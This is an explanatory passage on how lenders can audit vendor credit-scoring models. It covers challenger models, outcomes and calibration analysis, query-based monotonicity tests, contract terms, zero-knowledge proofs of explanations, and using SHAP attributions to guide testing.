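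*Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) reports a simulation in which additive models had nearly the same error whether they used a feature that directly affected the outcome or a correlated stand-in (0.528 and 0.539). Each model's curves correctly describe that model, but they can't establish what causes the outcome. This limitation matters more to a researcher than to a lender writing a refusal letter.

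A lender that wants a readable model may find none for sale. Rudin accepts that a company selling predictions one by one could lose its profits if its model were a simple formula that customers could see. She suggests requiring sellers of black boxes to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. A lender can make this report a condition of purchase without waiting for a law. If it can buy the underlying credit data separately, it can also build its own scorecard.

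### Running a challenger beside the vendor's model

A lender that keeps the vendor's model can build a readable model of its own, which banks call a challenger, and compare the two. The lender trains the challenger on its own repayment records, because a model trained on the vendor's scores would repeat the vendor's mistakes. The comparison requires an analyst's time and the scores the lender already receives, but no special access to the vendor's model.

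The useful cases are those where the models disagree. If each model flags the 640 riskiest of 10,000 borrowers and 440 names appear on both lists, the models disagree on 400 borrowers, 200 flagged only by each model.

| Flagged by | Borrowers | Later defaulted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both models | 440 | 270 |
| Vendor's model only | 200 | 50 |
| Challenger only | 200 | 80 |

The challenger did better where the two models disagreed. Because the challenger is readable, the lender can also look up why it flagged the 200 people that the vendor's model rated as safe. If 120 of them are self-employed, the lender has found a group to investigate.

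A related test is to add the vendor's score to the scorecard as a feature. If self-employment still helps predict default once the score is included, the vendor's model is missing something about self-employed borrowers.

Comparing a bought model with a challenger can give buyers reason to question what they are paying for, as the comparison between COMPAS and the three rules did. But it won't reveal mistakes that both models make, such as missing a new type of fraud. The challenger may also perform worse only because the vendor has data that the lender lacks. Its reasons don't belong in a refusal letter, because the vendor's model made the decision.

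### Comparing predictions with repayments

Outcomes analysis means checking whether a model's predictions came true. Afroogh and colleagues want research to move from explaining black boxes towards this kind of verification, and US banks are expected to do it under SR 26-2, even for models they buy. The researchers in Michigan used it to discover that the sepsis model missed two-thirds of cases.

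The lender stores every score with the date and model version, waits, and compares the scores with repayments. It should check calibration as well as accuracy. A model is calibrated if about 5% of the people to whom it gives a 5% risk go on to default. These are the vendor's results for the same 10,000 borrowers after a year:

| Group | Borrowers | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Defaulters flagged | Repayers flagged | Accuracy |
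| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Salaried | 9,000 | 460 | 400 | 300 | 300 | 95.6% |
| Self-employed | 1,000 | 40 | 100 | 20 | 20 | 90.0% |
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 500 | 320 | 320 | 95.0% |

Self-employed borrowers defaulted two and a half times as often as the model predicted, and it flagged only 20 of the 100 who defaulted. The predicted total in the bottom row is still exactly right, because the model predicted too many defaults among salaried borrowers and the two errors cancelled out. Its flags were correct for 95% of all borrowers, but a model that never flagged anybody would have been just as accurate.

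Results for small groups need more caution. If the model predicts 40 defaults among 1,000 people, the actual number typically differs by about six through chance, so chance would not explain 100 defaults. If it predicts two among 50 people, five or more will default about 5% of the time even when the predictions are right. A lender that checks twenty groups of that size and treats five or more defaults as a warning should therefore expect about one false alarm.

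The main drawback is that results take a year. In the meantime, the lender can look at early signs, such as a missed payment within six months, and check monthly whether average scores have shifted. It should repeat the full analysis at regular intervals and after each new version, using limits it set in advance.

The method only covers people the lender accepted, so a model that wrongly refuses good self-employed applicants could pass every check. To find out, the lender would have to accept a small random sample of applicants just below the cut-off and bear the extra defaults. The lender can also miss a failing group it didn't think to examine. US lenders generally aren't allowed to ask for an applicant's race outside mortgage lending, so they often have to estimate it before they can compare racial groups. The table also doesn't show why the model fails for self-employed people.

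### Asking the model one question

The lender can test the model's behaviour as well as its accuracy. To check whether a higher income ever lowers the score, it can take 300 past applications and request scores for each at eleven incomes from $20,000 to $120,000, keeping everything else the same. That takes 3,300 scores, far fewer than a single default KernelSHAP explanation can need.

If the model's score falls even once when only income is raised, that disproves the claim that higher income never lowers the score. The fall may be justified, for example by a rule against implausibly high incomes, but the vendor then has a specific result to explain.

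If no score falls, other applicants' scores still could, but the lender can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar applicants would see a fall between these income levels. (If the true share were 1%, the chance of finding none among 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.) The test has a 74% chance of missing a fault that affects one applicant in a thousand. It would also miss a dip between $52,000 and $54,000, because it goes straight from $50,000 to $60,000. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem avoids this problem only by assuming a limit on how fast the score can change.

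No finite number of queries can prove that an arbitrary model's score never falls as income rises. But a vendor can guarantee this by training the model under that constraint. Rudin counts such constraints as a modest form of interpretability. The lender could ask for the constraint and use queries to check that the vendor applied it.

A dishonest vendor might recognise a batch of near-identical applications and send them to a different model that gives more acceptable results. The lender can make this harder by spreading the queries over several weeks and mixing them with real applications. A more serious limitation is that each test covers only the inputs the lender chose to vary. A model that passes every test on income may still mark applicants down for their postcode.

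### Negotiating more access

Casper and colleagues argue that query access is not enough for a rigorous audit, partly because auditors can only learn about the inputs they think to try and can't study the parts of a system separately. For example, if a vendor's fraud rule sometimes overrides its credit model, the lender sees only the combined result. An auditor with the weights can search for failures more efficiently and trace them to a cause, and can use documentation and training data to decide where to look. Casper and colleagues suggest protecting trade secrets through secure facilities and legal agreements.

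Most lenders will never get the weights, but they can negotiate for some of this before they sign.

| Contract term | What it allows the lender to do |
| --- | --- |
| Documentation of the training data, the outcome predicted and test results by group | Notice that a model predicts the wrong thing, such as cost instead of illness |
| A version number on every score and notice of changes | Run the old and new versions side by side before switching |
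| A test service that accepts invented applicants | Ask direct questions at a known price |
| Rescoring with corrected data | Tell an applicant whether an error changed the decision |
| An audit by an independent expert with access to the model | Check the vendor's claims without seeing its secrets |

Small lenders have little bargaining power and audits are expensive, so several lenders might share an audit. Documentation is only the vendor's account of its own model. Lenders still need outcomes analysis, even with a generous contract.

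### Proving that an explanation came from the model in use

A vendor could calculate scores with one model and explanations with another. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to rule this out while keeping the model secret.

The vendor first publishes a commitment, a string of characters that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. For each applicant, it then supplies the prediction, a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof is a small file that lets anyone verify that the vendor calculated the prediction and the explanation correctly with the committed weights. The vendor can't pick convenient random samples for LIME, because the random numbers depend on one value that it fixed in advance and another that the customer sends.

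The customer could check a proof in about 0.12 seconds, and the file was no larger than 13 kilobytes. Generating each proof took up to a minute and a half on a server with 64 processors, so proofs for 10,000 refusals would take up to 250 hours of server time. The models were also tiny. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units and the random forests had five or six trees, while commercial boosted models often contain hundreds of trees. LIME used only 300 altered cases instead of its usual 5,000.

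The proof doesn't make LIME's answer faithful or stable, and it can't show that the applicant's data are correct or that the model predicts well. Yadav and colleagues add that a vendor could train the model itself to produce harmless-looking explanations alongside biased predictions, and that detecting this would require a separate proof of how the vendor trained it.

The commitment could be useful even without the proofs. If the vendor publishes one for every version, an auditor who later receives the model file can confirm that it is the committed version and recalculate old scores. This would take far less computation than generating a proof for every applicant.

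### Using SHAP and LIME to decide what to test

Attributions are safer to use when another test follows them. In the LendingClub study, the researchers ranked more than 80 features by their SHAP values in an XGBoost model and trained EBMs on the highest-ranked ones. Features beyond the first ten hardly improved the predictions. The ranking didn't have to be exactly right, because the researchers could measure the smaller model's accuracy on later loans. To use this method, the lender would need the vendor to rank the features in the vendor's model, or could train its own black box and rank the features in that.

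Attributions can also help explain a failure that outcomes analysis found. The lender could ask the vendor for SHAP values for the 80 self-employed defaulters whom the model failed to flag. If income raised most of their scores by an unusual amount, the lender might look at its application form and discover that many self-employed people had entered their turnover instead of profit.

The lender can then resubmit the 80 applications with the correct figures. If most of the scores fall sharply, the fault is in the form, which the lender can fix itself. If the scores barely change, the attributions were misleading, and checking them took 80 queries.
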